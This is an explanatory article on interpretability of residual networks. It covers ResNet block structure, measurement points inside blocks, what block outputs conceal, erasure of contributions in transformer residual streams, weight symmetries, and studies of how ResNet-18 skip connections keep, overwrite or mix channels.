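# Interpreting the internal components of residual neural network blocks

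## The parts of a residual block and where it can be measured

A residual neural network (ResNet) is a deep neural network built from residual blocks. Each block is a small group of layers, together with a step that adds the group's result to its input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for classifying photographs, and *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) traces its later spread to biomedical imaging, the game-playing system AlphaGo Zero and transformers, the architecture behind language models. Interpretability research tries to determine what the parts of a trained network compute. In a residual network, researchers have to choose where in each block to look. Many look only after the addition, when the layers' result and their input have already been combined into one set of numbers.

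He and colleagues wanted to fix a training problem. Networks that simply stacked more layers got worse beyond a certain depth, even on the images they trained on. On ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 18-layer network had an error rate of 27.94% and a plain 34-layer network 28.54%. This is odd, because the deeper network could match the shallower one if its extra layers just copied their input forward. Training, they suspected, had trouble finding layers that copy, so they wired the copy in. If H(x) is the mapping that a group of layers ought to compute from its input x, the layers now learn only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and the block adds x back:

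y = F(x) + x

A block only needs to bring F(x) to zero to copy its input. Adding x to F(x) in each block reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% with no extra parameters.

### Convolution, normalisation, ReLU and the skip connection

An image network of this type treats an image as a stack of grids of numbers. A photograph starts as three grids, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer uses filters to turn one stack into another. A 3×3 filter is a set of weights that covers a 3×3 patch of positions in every input grid at once. The layer multiplies each number under the filter by its weight, adds the products, writes the total at the matching position of a new grid and moves the filter on. Each filter produces one new grid, called a channel, which holds that filter's responses at all positions. With 64 input channels, a 3×3 filter has 576 weights, and a layer with 64 such filters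 produces 64 channels. If the filter moves two positions at a time (a stride of 2), the new grid is half as high and half as wide. A 1×1 filter only mixes the channels at a single position and doesn't cover neighbouring positions.

A convolution is a weighted sum, and two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single weighted sum. A network therefore needs a nonlinear function between convolutions. ResNets use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

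Batch normalisation keeps activations in a convenient range. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) proposed it to speed up training. During training, it rescales each channel using that channel's mean and variance over all positions and images in the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the mean and variance stay fixed, so every image is rescaled in the same way.

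The skip connection carries the block's input around these layers to the addition, and the layers it bypasses form the branch. These names vary in the literature. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls the branch the "residual path", while *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the skip connection the "residual connection".

### The basic block of ResNet-18

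ResNet-18 begins with a 7×7 convolution and a pooling step, which together turn the image into 64 channels of 56×56 positions. Eight residual blocks follow, in four stages of two. The stages have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, on grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. A final layer turns the averaged channels into class scores. Each block contains two convolutions, and these sixteen, plus the first convolution and the final layer, are the eighteen layers in the name.

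PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the implementation in a widely available software library, gives the exact order of operations inside a block:

1. a 3×3 convolution reads the block's input;
2. batch normalisation rescales each of the resulting channels;
3. ReLU sets the negative values to zero;
4. a second 3×3 convolution reads what remains;
5. a second batch normalisation rescales its channels;
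6. the block adds its own input, number by number, channel by channel;
7. ReLU sets the negative values of the sum to zero.

Steps 1 to 5 are the branch. No ReLU stands between step 5 and the addition, so the branch can lower a channel as well as raise it. Suppose that at some position a channel enters with the value 2.0 and the branch produces −0.5. The sum is 1.5, and the block outputs it unchanged. If the channel enters with 0.4 and the branch produces −1.1, the sum is −0.7, and the final ReLU sets the output to zero. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), He, Zhang and colleagues moved that final ReLU before the addition, so the branch could no longer lower a channel. This also made the network less accurate: the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, rose from 6.61% to 7.84%.

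### Downsampling blocks, bottlenecks and pre-activation

Three of the eight blocks in ResNet-18 cannot add their input directly to the branch output, because the two have different shapes. These downsampling blocks come at the start of the second, third and fourth stages, where the first convolution has a stride of 2 and twice as many filters. In the second stage, for example, 64 grids of 56×56 become 128 grids of 28×28. The skip connection in these blocks therefore contains a projection, which is a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 followed by batch normalisation. The projection mixes the input's channels and uses only one position in four. Its output can be negative, unlike the output of an ordinary earlier block. He and colleagues also tried projections on every skip connection. This reduced the 34-layer network's error from 24.52% to 24.19%, which they considered too little to justify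 the extra parameters, and most skip connections in the standard networks remain plain copies.

The deeper networks of the family use a different branch. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, called bottlenecks, of three convolutions each. In the first stage, a 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution works on those 64, and another 1×1 convolution restores 256. Batch normalisation follows each convolution, and ReLU follows the first two normalisations; the addition and the last ReLU are as before. The 3×3 filters, the only ones that compare neighbouring positions, therefore work on a quarter as many channels as are recorded at the block's output. Comparisons between studies can go wrong because implementations differ in where they put the stride in a downsampling bottleneck. The original design puts it on the first 1×1 convolution, whereas PyTorch's version puts it on the 3×3, so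 the first inner tensor has four times as many positions in PyTorch's version.

The remaining variant, the pre-activation design, changes what comes after the addition. In 2016 He and colleagues moved normalisation and ReLU in front of each convolution, so that a branch with two convolutions runs normalisation, ReLU, convolution, normalisation, ReLU, convolution. Nothing follows the addition, which makes the arithmetic of a whole stage simple. If x₁ is the input of some block and F₁, F₂ and so on are the successive branches, then x₂ = x₁ + F₁(x₁), and x₃ = x₂ + F₂(x₂) = x₁ + F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂). Each block's output is therefore x₁ plus the outputs of all the branches since, at least until the next downsampling block. Researchers call this running sum, which successive blocks read from and add to, the residual stream. After the last block, the design has one more normalisation and ReLU before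 the classifier.

In the original design, the equation holds only approximately, because a ReLU sets negative values in the sum to zero after every block. How closely it holds depends on depth. He and colleagues observed that after some training the sums were mostly positive, so the ReLU changed little, but that it zeroed values more often in a network with a thousand layers. Pre-activation reduced the CIFAR-10 error more in the deeper network, which fits this explanation. The error fell from 5.93% to 5.46% with 164 layers and from 7.61% to 4.92% with 1,001 layers.

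A transformer layer consists of two consecutive residual blocks. The first block's branch is an attention operation, which moves information between positions in a text. The second block's branch is a small feed-forward network applied at each position separately. Most current language models normalise at the start of each branch and put nothing after the addition, which makes them similar to the pre-activation ResNet.

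### Five measurement points

A researcher can record a residual block's activations at five points. The table lists their sizes in the second block of the first stage as channels × height × width.

| Measurement point | What it contains | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block input | what enters the block, before the paths divide | 64×56×56 | 256×56×56 |
| Inner activations | what the layers inside the branch produce on the way, usually taken after a ReLU | 64×56×56 | 64×56×56 |
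| Branch output | what the branch produces just before the addition | 64×56×56 | 256×56×56 |
| Sum before ReLU | skip path plus branch output | 64×56×56 | 256×56×56 |
| Block output | what leaves the block, after the final ReLU where there is one | 64×56×56 | 256×56×56 |

The block output of one block is the block input of the next. In a pre-activation network, the sum before ReLU and the block output are the same tensor (an array of numbers, here a stack of grids), which leaves four measurement points. A downsampling block has one more tensor, the projected input, and comparing the two paths requires recording it instead of the block input. Longon (2024) does this in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, using "input" to mean the previous block's output in an ordinary block and the projection's output in a downsampling block. The later *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the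 Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) labels the skip path In, the branch output Pre, and the result after the addition Post.

Researchers often use three tools at these points. Feature visualisation adjusts an image's pixels step by step to activate a chosen channel or neuron as strongly as possible. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on recorded activations, without changing the network, to measure how well a weighted sum of those activations predicts the image's class or some other label. Ablation means removing a component from a trained network, or replacing its activation with a constant, and recording what changes. For instance, *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the removal of single blocks. Kaiming He and colleagues use "ablation" more loosely, for experiments in which they altered the design and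 trained a new network each time. Those experiments test what a network can learn without a part, rather than what a trained network does with it.

### Why many studies record only block outputs

One reason is the number of tensors. A bottleneck block performs ten operations (three convolutions, three normalisations, two inner ReLUs, the addition and the final ReLU), and each produces a tensor. The 16 blocks of ResNet-50 therefore produce 160 tensors, and the projections in four of the blocks add another eight. Only 16 of these 168 tensors are block outputs.

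PyTorch also makes a block's output easier to record than the sum before the ReLU. Activations are usually recorded with a hook, a function that runs when a chosen module finishes and receives its output. As PyTorch's *Feature Extraction in TorchVision using Torch FX* (2021) explains, hooks attach only to modules. A whole block is a module, but the addition inside it is just a line of code, so a hook can't record the sum directly. The experiments in *The Sign Code* (2026) instead use five hooks on every block of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and compute the sum from the two recorded paths. PyTorch's code adds the skip path into the memory that already holds the branch output, then applies the ReLU there too. A hook that keeps a reference to the branch output instead of a copy will therefore hold the block output by the time the block has finished. A newer tool lists the addition under its own name,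 such as "layer4.1.add". But according to PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection*, a user who asks for "layer4" gets the last operation of that stage, which is a block output.

Within a stage, all block outputs have the same shape and the skip connection adds channel 60 to channel 60, so it makes sense to follow channel 60 from block to block. It can't be followed into a bottleneck, because channel 60 of the 64 inner channels has no particular tie to channel 60 of the 256 outside. In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) relied on this correspondence between channels of successive block outputs. For channels of ResNet-50, they collected the nine ImageNet images that activated each channel most strongly after each block, and compared these sets along a stage. They did not compare across stages, where the correspondence no longer holds, and they noted that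 they had not examined the convolutions inside the blocks.

Finally, the block is a natural unit of depth. Li and Papyan count a ResNet-34 as 16 steps and draw an image's passage through the network as a line of dots, one per block. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) places probes at the additions of ResNet-50 to examine whether successive blocks keep refining one representation or at some point change it fundamentally. A probe at the sixth addition got 79% of validation images wrong, and deeper ones did better. *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024) takes its heat maps, which mark the image regions that matter to a network's decision, from only the last block of each stage, or four of the 33 blocks in ResNet-101.

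The block output is still the obvious place to measure how much the network as a whole has computed by a given depth, because in an ordinary ResNet everything that later layers receive passes through it. The interior can be measured too. In the first paper on ResNets, He and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each 3×3 convolution's output on CIFAR-10, after normalisation and before any ReLU or addition. They found smaller values in ResNets than in plain networks of the same depth, and smaller values again in deeper ResNets. They concluded that an individual layer changes the signal less when there are more layers.

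Chu and colleagues examined two branch outputs for channel 1660 in the last stage of ResNet-50. Among the nine images that most strongly activated the channel, one showed a tandem bicycle after the first block, six after the second and all nine after the third. Judged by the block outputs alone, the channel looks like a single detector that improves with each block. The branch outputs added in the second and third blocks looked narrower. One responded to bicycles with two seats and the other to spokes. The researchers chose this one channel because it was interesting, so it can't show how common the pattern is, but it does show that a branch can contribute something that does not appear in the images that most strongly activate the sum.

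ResNet-50 has about 15,000 channels in its branch outputs alone, too many to inspect by eye, so researchers who record the inside of residual blocks use statistics that summarise a whole layer, such as the standard deviations used by He and colleagues. But two layers can have the same standard deviation and respond to quite different things in an image, so similar statistics do not show that components do similar work.

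## What the sum of two paths conceals

A researcher who records only a block's output can miss three things. Some information from the block's input or inside the branch is lost, and no method can recover it from the output. A contribution can be unassigned, because a number in the output could have come from the skip path, the branch or both. The mechanism can also be undetermined even when the researcher has the full input and branch output, because many different sets of weights inside the branch would have turned one into the other.

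Recording one of the two paths is usually enough to tell which of them made a contribution, but finding out how the branch produced it requires measurements and interventions inside the branch. It is hard to show that information has been lost, because the usual test is a linear probe, which can fail on information that is still present. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes such a failure in a transformer. The experimenters took the direction that a linear probe used to predict an object's spatial extent and erased it from the output of block 1. A new probe trained on what remained explained almost none of the variation in extent, compared with 90% before the erasure. After the next block's attention operation, a probe explained 91%, almost exactly as much as in the untouched network. The information had stayed in the residual stream in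 a form that a linear probe could not use.

### Why block outputs seem to be enough

There is a serious argument for recording only block outputs, which goes beyond convenience:

1. The layers after a block receive the block's output and nothing else.
2. After training, those layers are a fixed function, so the same block output always leads to the same answer.
3. Anything inside the block that affects the answer must therefore do so by changing the block output.
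4. So a researcher who has the block outputs has everything that matters.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct for an ordinary ResNet. They also hold in a transformer if "block output" means the stream at every position in the text, since attention reads from other positions. The end of a block is also a better place to cut a network in two than the middle. Inside a block, the skip connection carries the input past the cut, so the inner activations alone do not determine what follows. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, which studies how a change in one layer's weights can compensate for a change in another's. They could extend their main result to a cut at the end of a residual block, but found no way to extend it to a cut inside one.

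Step 4 is true only for predicting what the rest of the network will do, since running the remaining layers on the block output gives the exact answer. The output doesn't show how the block produced it. One block might copy a channel from its input while another computes the same values in its branch. If their outputs agree on every image, no measurement at the output can distinguish them, but they would behave differently if someone changed the input or removed the branch.

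*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did much to make the residual stream the main object of study. It describes a transformer's residual stream as a communication channel, in which whatever a layer adds stays unless another layer deletes it.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provides the best recent support for working on the stream alone. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few recurring patterns called features, on the residual stream at each layer. They then linked the features of successive layers into a graph, leaving out the attention and feed-forward networks, and argued that this preserves the flow of information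 "without loss". On 1,500 ImageNet images, the sets of features they selected accounted for 94.1% of the class score in a standard vision transformer, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP, averaged over sets of different sizes. Random sets of features accounted for between 27% and 30%.

The researchers also used the graph to find and remove misleading features in seven ImageNet classes. For example, photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and the network had learned to use graffiti to identify them. After the removal, the network's score for distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its overall accuracy barely changed, going from 0.849 to 0.848.

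This is strong evidence that the stream is enough to identify which features a network represents and which of them matter to an answer. But the researchers estimated the links in the graph from gradients, not from the stream. Those gradients pass through the attention and feed-forward networks that the graph omits, and the researchers acknowledge that their model does not explain what those networks do. Elhage and colleagues had been wary of studying the stream directly because, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They expected this to make the stream's contents unusually hard to interpret, so they preferred to trace the connections between pairs of layers.

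### One channel at one position

The value of one channel at one position is enough to show what the addition does in an ordinary ResNet-18 block, where the skip connection copies the block's input unchanged.

| Input | Branch output | Sum before ReLU | Block output | Branch output as worked out from input and block output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
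| 1 | −4 | −3 | 0 | −1 or lower |

The block output is 2 in three of the rows, but in one the block left the channel alone, in another it filled an empty channel, and in the third it cut a strong response by more than half. In ResNet-18, Longon found channels that blocks mostly keep, channels that they mostly overwrite and channels that they mix. The branch's contribution can't be determined from the output alone, but a researcher who also records the input can subtract it from the output to get the contribution: 2 − 2 = 0, 2 − 0 = 2 and 2 − 5 = −3. Since one block's input is the previous block's output, a researcher who has saved all the block outputs of a stage can already do this for most of its blocks.

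Subtraction fails in the last row. The input of 1 and the branch output of −4 sum to −3, which the final ReLU sets to zero. From the input and the final output, a researcher can infer only that the branch output was −1 or lower. Subtracting gives 0 − 1 = −1, the highest value the branch could have produced, and so underestimates how strongly the branch opposed the channel. The ReLU has discarded the exact value, so the only remedy is to record the branch output or the sum before the ReLU.

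The lost information doesn't affect the network's answer for this image, because the later layers receive a zero either way. It matters when an experimenter intervenes. Suppose the experimenter raises the input from 1 to 3 and the branch output stays the same. A block with a branch output of −1 now outputs 2, while one with a branch output of −4 still outputs 0, although both produced 0 before the intervention.

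In a downsampling block, the researcher has to subtract the projected input, taken either from a hook or by running the projection on the recorded input. Because the projection mixes channels, even a perfect subtraction does not show which input channel the skip path's contribution came from. A positive contribution from the branch can also disappear. If the projected value is −2 and the branch produces 1.5, the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0.

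Part of the sum in these downsampling blocks also cannot be assigned to either path, even with every tensor recorded. The batch normalisations at the end of the projection and the branch each add a learned constant to every channel, and only the total of the two constants affects the network. Adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other would change both recorded paths but leave every block output the same. How the total is split between the paths is therefore an accident of training. Comparisons of the two paths are safer when based on how each varies from image to image.

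In pre-activation ResNets and most current language models, no operation follows the addition, so subtracting a block's input from its output gives exactly what the block added. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) defines a transformer layer's contribution this way, as the stream after the layer minus the stream before it. But that difference combines what attention and the feed-forward network each added, and separating them requires also measuring the stream between the two.

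### Contributions that later layers erase

Subtraction works across one block. Across several, opposite contributions can cancel: if one block adds 3 to a channel and the next takes 3 away, the channel looks as though neither had touched it. The clearest documented case comes from GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output of each of its components through the stream. If **b** is what a component wrote and **a** is the stream at some later point, the share of **b** still present is

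**a** · **b** / ‖**b**‖²

This projection ratio is 1 when the contribution is intact and 0 when none of it remains along its own direction. Each attention operation in the model consists of eight parallel parts called heads. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L0H2 is a head in the lowest layer. On 300 samples of training text, L0H2's ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention operation in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed 90.7% of L0H2's output (the median; the middle half of the cases ran from 70% to 113%).

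The six heads might have written in that direction regardless of L0H2's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the signal that the six heads copy from, and left everything else in place. The ratio after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to what L0H2 had written.

The finding undermines direct logit attribution, a popular way of crediting components. This method multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix and treats the result as the component's effect on the score of each possible next word, as if no later layer altered that output. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it credits L0H2 with raising the score of "bottom" relative to "top". Janiak and colleagues then gave the head unrelated text as input 300 times, and the credit did not change, so the head's output in favour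 of "bottom" did not depend on the prompt. Later heads largely removed that output, and their own attribution tended to run in the opposite direction (a correlation of −0.70).

The experiment concerns one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues define erasure as writing, reading and then removal, but they measured only the writing and the removal, so the experiment leaves open whether anything reads L0H2's output before it is erased. The experiment is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' earlier suggestion that components might delete old contributions to free up room in the residual stream, but it does not establish it.

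Researchers have since looked for erasure in much larger models. Csordás and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the stream it was added to, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for unrelated ones and 1 for the same direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity was negative for most layers in the first half and positive from about the middle onwards. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports the same change of sign in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Csordás and colleagues point out that the measure is crude, because if a layer erases one feature and writes a new one, the new one does not show up in the score.

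*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of different layers. In five of seven families of language models, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned. The effect was absent in GPT-2 and Phi. Patrawala and colleagues proposed that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, the cancellation between layers would show which candidate features were removed.

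Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested whether a feed-forward network specifically opposes what the previous layer has just written. They removed the previous layer's contribution from the network's input and measured how much less the network then wrote against it. As a control, they did the same with a contribution that the previous layer had made at a different word. In all ten models with gated feed-forward networks, the network opposed the control at least as strongly, so its opposition was not specific to what the previous layer had just written.

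Their explanation is the shape of the activation function. In a gated network, each neuron has a gate that controls how much of its signal passes. The usual gate functions are slightly negative when the gate is closed, so a closed neuron passes a small negative copy of its signal. Many neurons write in roughly the direction they read, so when closed they subtract a little of what they read. Most gates are closed at any given word, so together they shrink whatever is in the stream. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the function, the average similarity of neighbouring layers in the region they studied rose from −0.184 to +0.021. The same extra training without that change left it at −0.170.

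This may also explain why two earlier results seem to conflict. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) analyzed the weights of 12 models and found that neurons that reinforce what they read dominate the early and middle layers, while neurons that oppose it are more common in later layers. Csordás and colleagues seem to have measured the reverse. But a reinforcing neuron subtracts when its gate is closed, so early layers full of such neurons can still write against the stream. This is probably only part of the explanation, because attention also contributes to the measured similarity.

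L0H2 differs because attention heads erased its output and GELU-4L has no gated neurons. But Janiak and colleagues did not run the control that Dam and Gopalakrishnan used, so the six heads might have opposed other contributions in the same way.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to image networks. Patrawala and colleagues cite work on vision transformers in which layers' contributions were positively aligned. Convolutional ResNets use ReLU, which is exactly zero for negative inputs, so the leak through closed gates cannot occur in them. However, their branches can still lower a channel that an earlier block raised, and in the block output that channel would look the same as one that no block had changed.

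Early contributions to the residual stream may survive poorly even when no later component specifically erases them. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that in a 12-layer language model, about a tenth of a direction written into the stream before the second layer remained at the output, compared with up to eight tenths of one written in the last third of the layers. A small trace in the final stream is therefore weak evidence that an early component did little, since later layers may have used its contribution before it faded.

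### Different weights with the same branch function

Recording both paths of a ResNet-18 block on every image gives the exact branch output, but different weights could produce the same output. For example, two of the 64 inner channels can be swapped by exchanging their filters in the first convolution, their normalisation settings, and the second convolution's weights for them. The branch output stays the same because the second convolution adds the same products in a different order. The 64 channels can be ordered in more than 10⁸⁹ ways, all of which give the same output.

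Rescaling an inner channel can also leave the block's output unchanged. If the learned scale and shift in the channel's normalisation are multiplied by 10, ReLU passes the factor on, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), and dividing the second convolution's weights for that channel by 10 removes it. Multiplying the first convolution's filter instead would have no effect, since batch normalisation cancels the change. The factor must be positive, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. Godfrey and colleagues showed that reordering and positive rescaling are the only invertible linear changes to a set of channels that pass through ReLU in this way.

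The channels at the block's output can be reordered less freely, because the same reordering must be applied in every layer that the skip connections join.

Separately trained networks differ by more than the order and scale of their channels, so matching up the channels does not remove every difference. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers without skip connections, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They attached the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and allowed only reordering and rescaling where the two met. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10%, which is surprisingly little, but the drop was clearly smaller when an unrestricted linear map joined the networks.

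Branches can also reach the same output by different calculations. Suppose a branch has to compute the size of a brightness difference d, whatever its sign, and d always lies between −10 and 10. One branch could use the inner channels ReLU(d) and ReLU(−d) and add them. Another could use ReLU(d) and ReLU(d + 10), and compute

2 × ReLU(d) − ReLU(d + 10) + 10

For d = 3 this is 6 − 13 + 10 = 3, and for d = −3 it is 0 − 7 + 10 = 3. Both branches give the correct size for every d in the range, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. The first has a separate detector for each direction of the edge, while the second has only one detector and a channel that is active for almost every input.

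Ablation can distinguish the two branches. Setting ReLU(d) to zero when d = 3 changes the first branch's output from 3 to 0 and the second's from 3 to −3. Intervening inside the branch can thus rule out explanations that fit the recorded inputs and outputs equally well, but more than one may remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several parts of a network could each reproduce the same behaviour, and a single part could be interpreted in several ways. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests researchers use to match an algorithm to a network's internal states.

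## Skip connections: channels that are kept, overwritten or mixed

When a block adds its branch output to its input, a channel can keep responding to what it responded to before, switch to something the branch has computed, or respond to both. Longon measured which of these happens to each channel of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 that comes with PyTorch. The study is small and by a single researcher, but it examines the input and the branch output channel by channel, which is rare for convolutional networks.

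### The mix ratio

For each channel, Longon looked at the neuron in the centre of the grid. Feature visualisation produced one image that strongly activates this neuron in the block's input and another that strongly activates it in the branch output. These are the preferred images of the input and of the branch. Longon then fed both images to the network and compared the neuron's responses after the addition:

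mix ratio = output's response to the input's preferred image ÷ output's response to the branch's preferred image

Suppose the input's preferred image shows a curve and the branch's preferred image shows fur. If the output responds with 4 to the curve and 1 to the fur, the ratio is 4 and the block has mostly kept the channel. If the responses are 1 and 4, the ratio is 0.25 and the block has mostly overwritten it. A ratio near 1 means both images activate the output about equally, which Longon compares to an OR gate. Longon capped the ratio at 5 and assigned 5 to channels with a negative branch response.

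PyTorch numbers the stages from 1 and the blocks within a stage from 0, so block 2.1 is the second block of the second stage. Longon left out block 1.0 because its input comes from a pooling step where feature visualisation often has no gradient to follow. The table covers the other seven blocks. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it, and the filter sizes and strides determine its width. The last column gives the number of scale-invariant channels Longon counted in 2025. In the downsampling blocks (2.0, 3.0 and 4.0), "input" means the projected input.

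| Block | Channels | Receptive field of input (pixels) | Receptive field of branch output (pixels) | Mix ratios | Scale-invariant channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64 | 27 | 43 | spread out | 6 |
| 2.0 | 128 | 43 | 67 | mostly low | 2 |
| 2.1 | 128 | 67 | 99 | spread out | 23 |
| 3.0 | 256 | 99 | 147 | mostly low | 0 |
| 3.1 | 256 | 147 | 211 | spread out | 46 |
| 4.0 | 512 | 211 | 307 | mostly low | 0 |
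| 4.1 | 512 | 307 | 435 | all below 0.25 | 0 |

Longon does not explain why downsampling blocks overwrite so much. One possible reason is that the projection has just mixed the previous stage's channels into a new set, so the new channels have no established features to keep.

Block 4.1 is more puzzling because its skip connection is a plain copy, yet all 512 of its channels have ratios below 0.25. Longon looked at the block's highest-ratio channels and suggested that the input and branch features had become so similar that the input was redundant. That is hard to reconcile with the low ratios, because if both preferred images showed the same feature, the input's image would activate the branch too, and the output should respond well to both.

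A low ratio does not show that the branch erased anything, either. Suppose the input's preferred image produces 2 on the skip path and 0 in the branch, while the branch's preferred image produces 0 and 20. The ratio is 2/20 = 0.1, although the block has passed on the input's feature at full strength. Now suppose the first image produces 5 on the skip path and −4.5 in the branch, while the second produces 0 and 5. The ratio is still 0.5/5 = 0.1, but the branch has removed 90% of the input's response. "Overwritten" describes this second channel well, whereas in the first the new feature is just much stronger than the old one.

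### Small weights and negative branch outputs

To find out how a block keeps a channel, Longon compared weights in the three blocks whose ratios are spread out. Channels with higher ratios had significantly smaller weights in the branch's second convolution and in the batch normalisation after it. Longon concluded that the network uses small weights to suppress the branch's output, so the input passes through almost unchanged.

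The convolution weights are weak evidence for this, because the normalisation that follows cancels any change in their overall size. The argument therefore depends on the normalisation's learned scale. With a scale of 0.1, the branch output typically varies by only about 0.1, however large the filter. This shows that the branch contributes little variation to the channels with high ratios. But the ratio already measures nearly the same thing, since a branch output that hardly varies cannot raise the output much, even for the branch's preferred image.

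Longon then looked for signs that the branch inhibits the features it overwrites, counting channels with a ratio below 1 as overwritten and those above 1 as kept. The branch's response to the input's preferred image was often negative. In blocks 2.1 and 3.1 it was significantly lower in overwritten channels, but many kept channels had negative responses too. The comparison is also partly circular, because the branch's response to that image is one of the two terms in the ratio's numerator and a negative response automatically lowers the ratio.

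In a second test, using photographs, Longon took the ImageNet validation images that gave each channel a positive input and calculated the rank correlation between the channel's input and branch output. If branches erase what they overwrite, their output should fall as the input rises, and overwritten channels should have more negative correlations than kept ones. They did in block 3.1, but not in 1.1 or 2.1. Longon called the results conflicting and thought that ResNet-18 might rely more on large branch weights. In most "overwritten" channels, a strong new feature would then simply outweigh the old one.

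### Scale invariance from the addition

A car's wheel covers more pixels when the car is close, and a network has to recognise it at either size. A channel is scale-invariant if it responds about equally to small and large versions of the same feature. Longon's follow-up study, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, argues that some residual blocks make channels scale-invariant by adding the outputs of their two paths. Earlier research on InceptionV1, an image network without skip connections, had found separate units that respond to the same feature at different sizes.

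Suppose a channel of the block's input detects thin cylinders, and the same channel of the branch output detects thick ones:

| Image | Input | Branch output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin cylinder | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Thick cylinder | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The sum is scale-invariant even though neither path is on its own. The branch's convolutions still have to detect the thick cylinder, and training has to put that detector in the same channel as the detector for the thin cylinder. The addition then combines them without another layer. It makes sense that the branch detects the larger version, because its neurons have larger receptive fields. In block 3.1, for example, an input neuron covers a region 147 pixels wide and a branch neuron covers 211.

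To find such channels, Longon applied two criteria:

1. Doubling the size of the input's preferred image must increase the branch's response to it, and the increased response must be positive. Longon doubled the size by cutting out the central 112×112 pixels and stretching them to 224×224.
2. The mix ratio must be between 2/3 and 3/2, so that the output responds about equally to both preferred images.

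Six channels in block 1.1 passed (9.4% of the block), two in 2.0 (1.5%), 23 in 2.1 and 46 in 3.1 (about 18% in each). No channel passed in the other three blocks. The passing channels included detectors for oriented cylinders, a spotted texture and a complex curve. For the channels Longon displayed, the nine photographs that most strongly activated the input shared none with the top nine for the branch, while the output's top nine often contained some of each. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a channel that mixes two unrelated features would also produce it.

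The absence of passing channels in the last stage is consistent with the size of its receptive fields. In block 4.0, a neuron in the projected input already covers 211 of the image's 224 pixels, which leaves little room for a larger version of the same feature. Longon's 2024 study found only a few candidates in blocks 4.0 and 4.1 even without the condition on the mix ratio, so these blocks had few pairs of small and large features, in addition to lacking balanced mixing. In block 3.0, by contrast, an appreciable share of channels qualified once Longon dropped the mix-ratio condition, though fewer than in the neighbouring blocks.

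Some of the 77 channels are probably false positives. The first criterion accepts any increase in the branch's response, however small, and an enlarged image differs from the original in more than size. Neither study reports how many channels would pass if the image were rotated, for example, instead of enlarged. Longon's earlier test, from 2024, was stricter because it also required that shrinking the branch's preferred image increase the input's response. Longon still called the criteria insufficient and expected false positives.

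In the 2024 study, Longon also repeated the test with each neuron's nine most activating photographs in place of the optimised images. Twenty-three channels passed both versions: one in block 1.1, four in 2.0, nine in 2.1 and nine in 3.1. These are better candidates than the rest because their results do not depend on artificial images alone.

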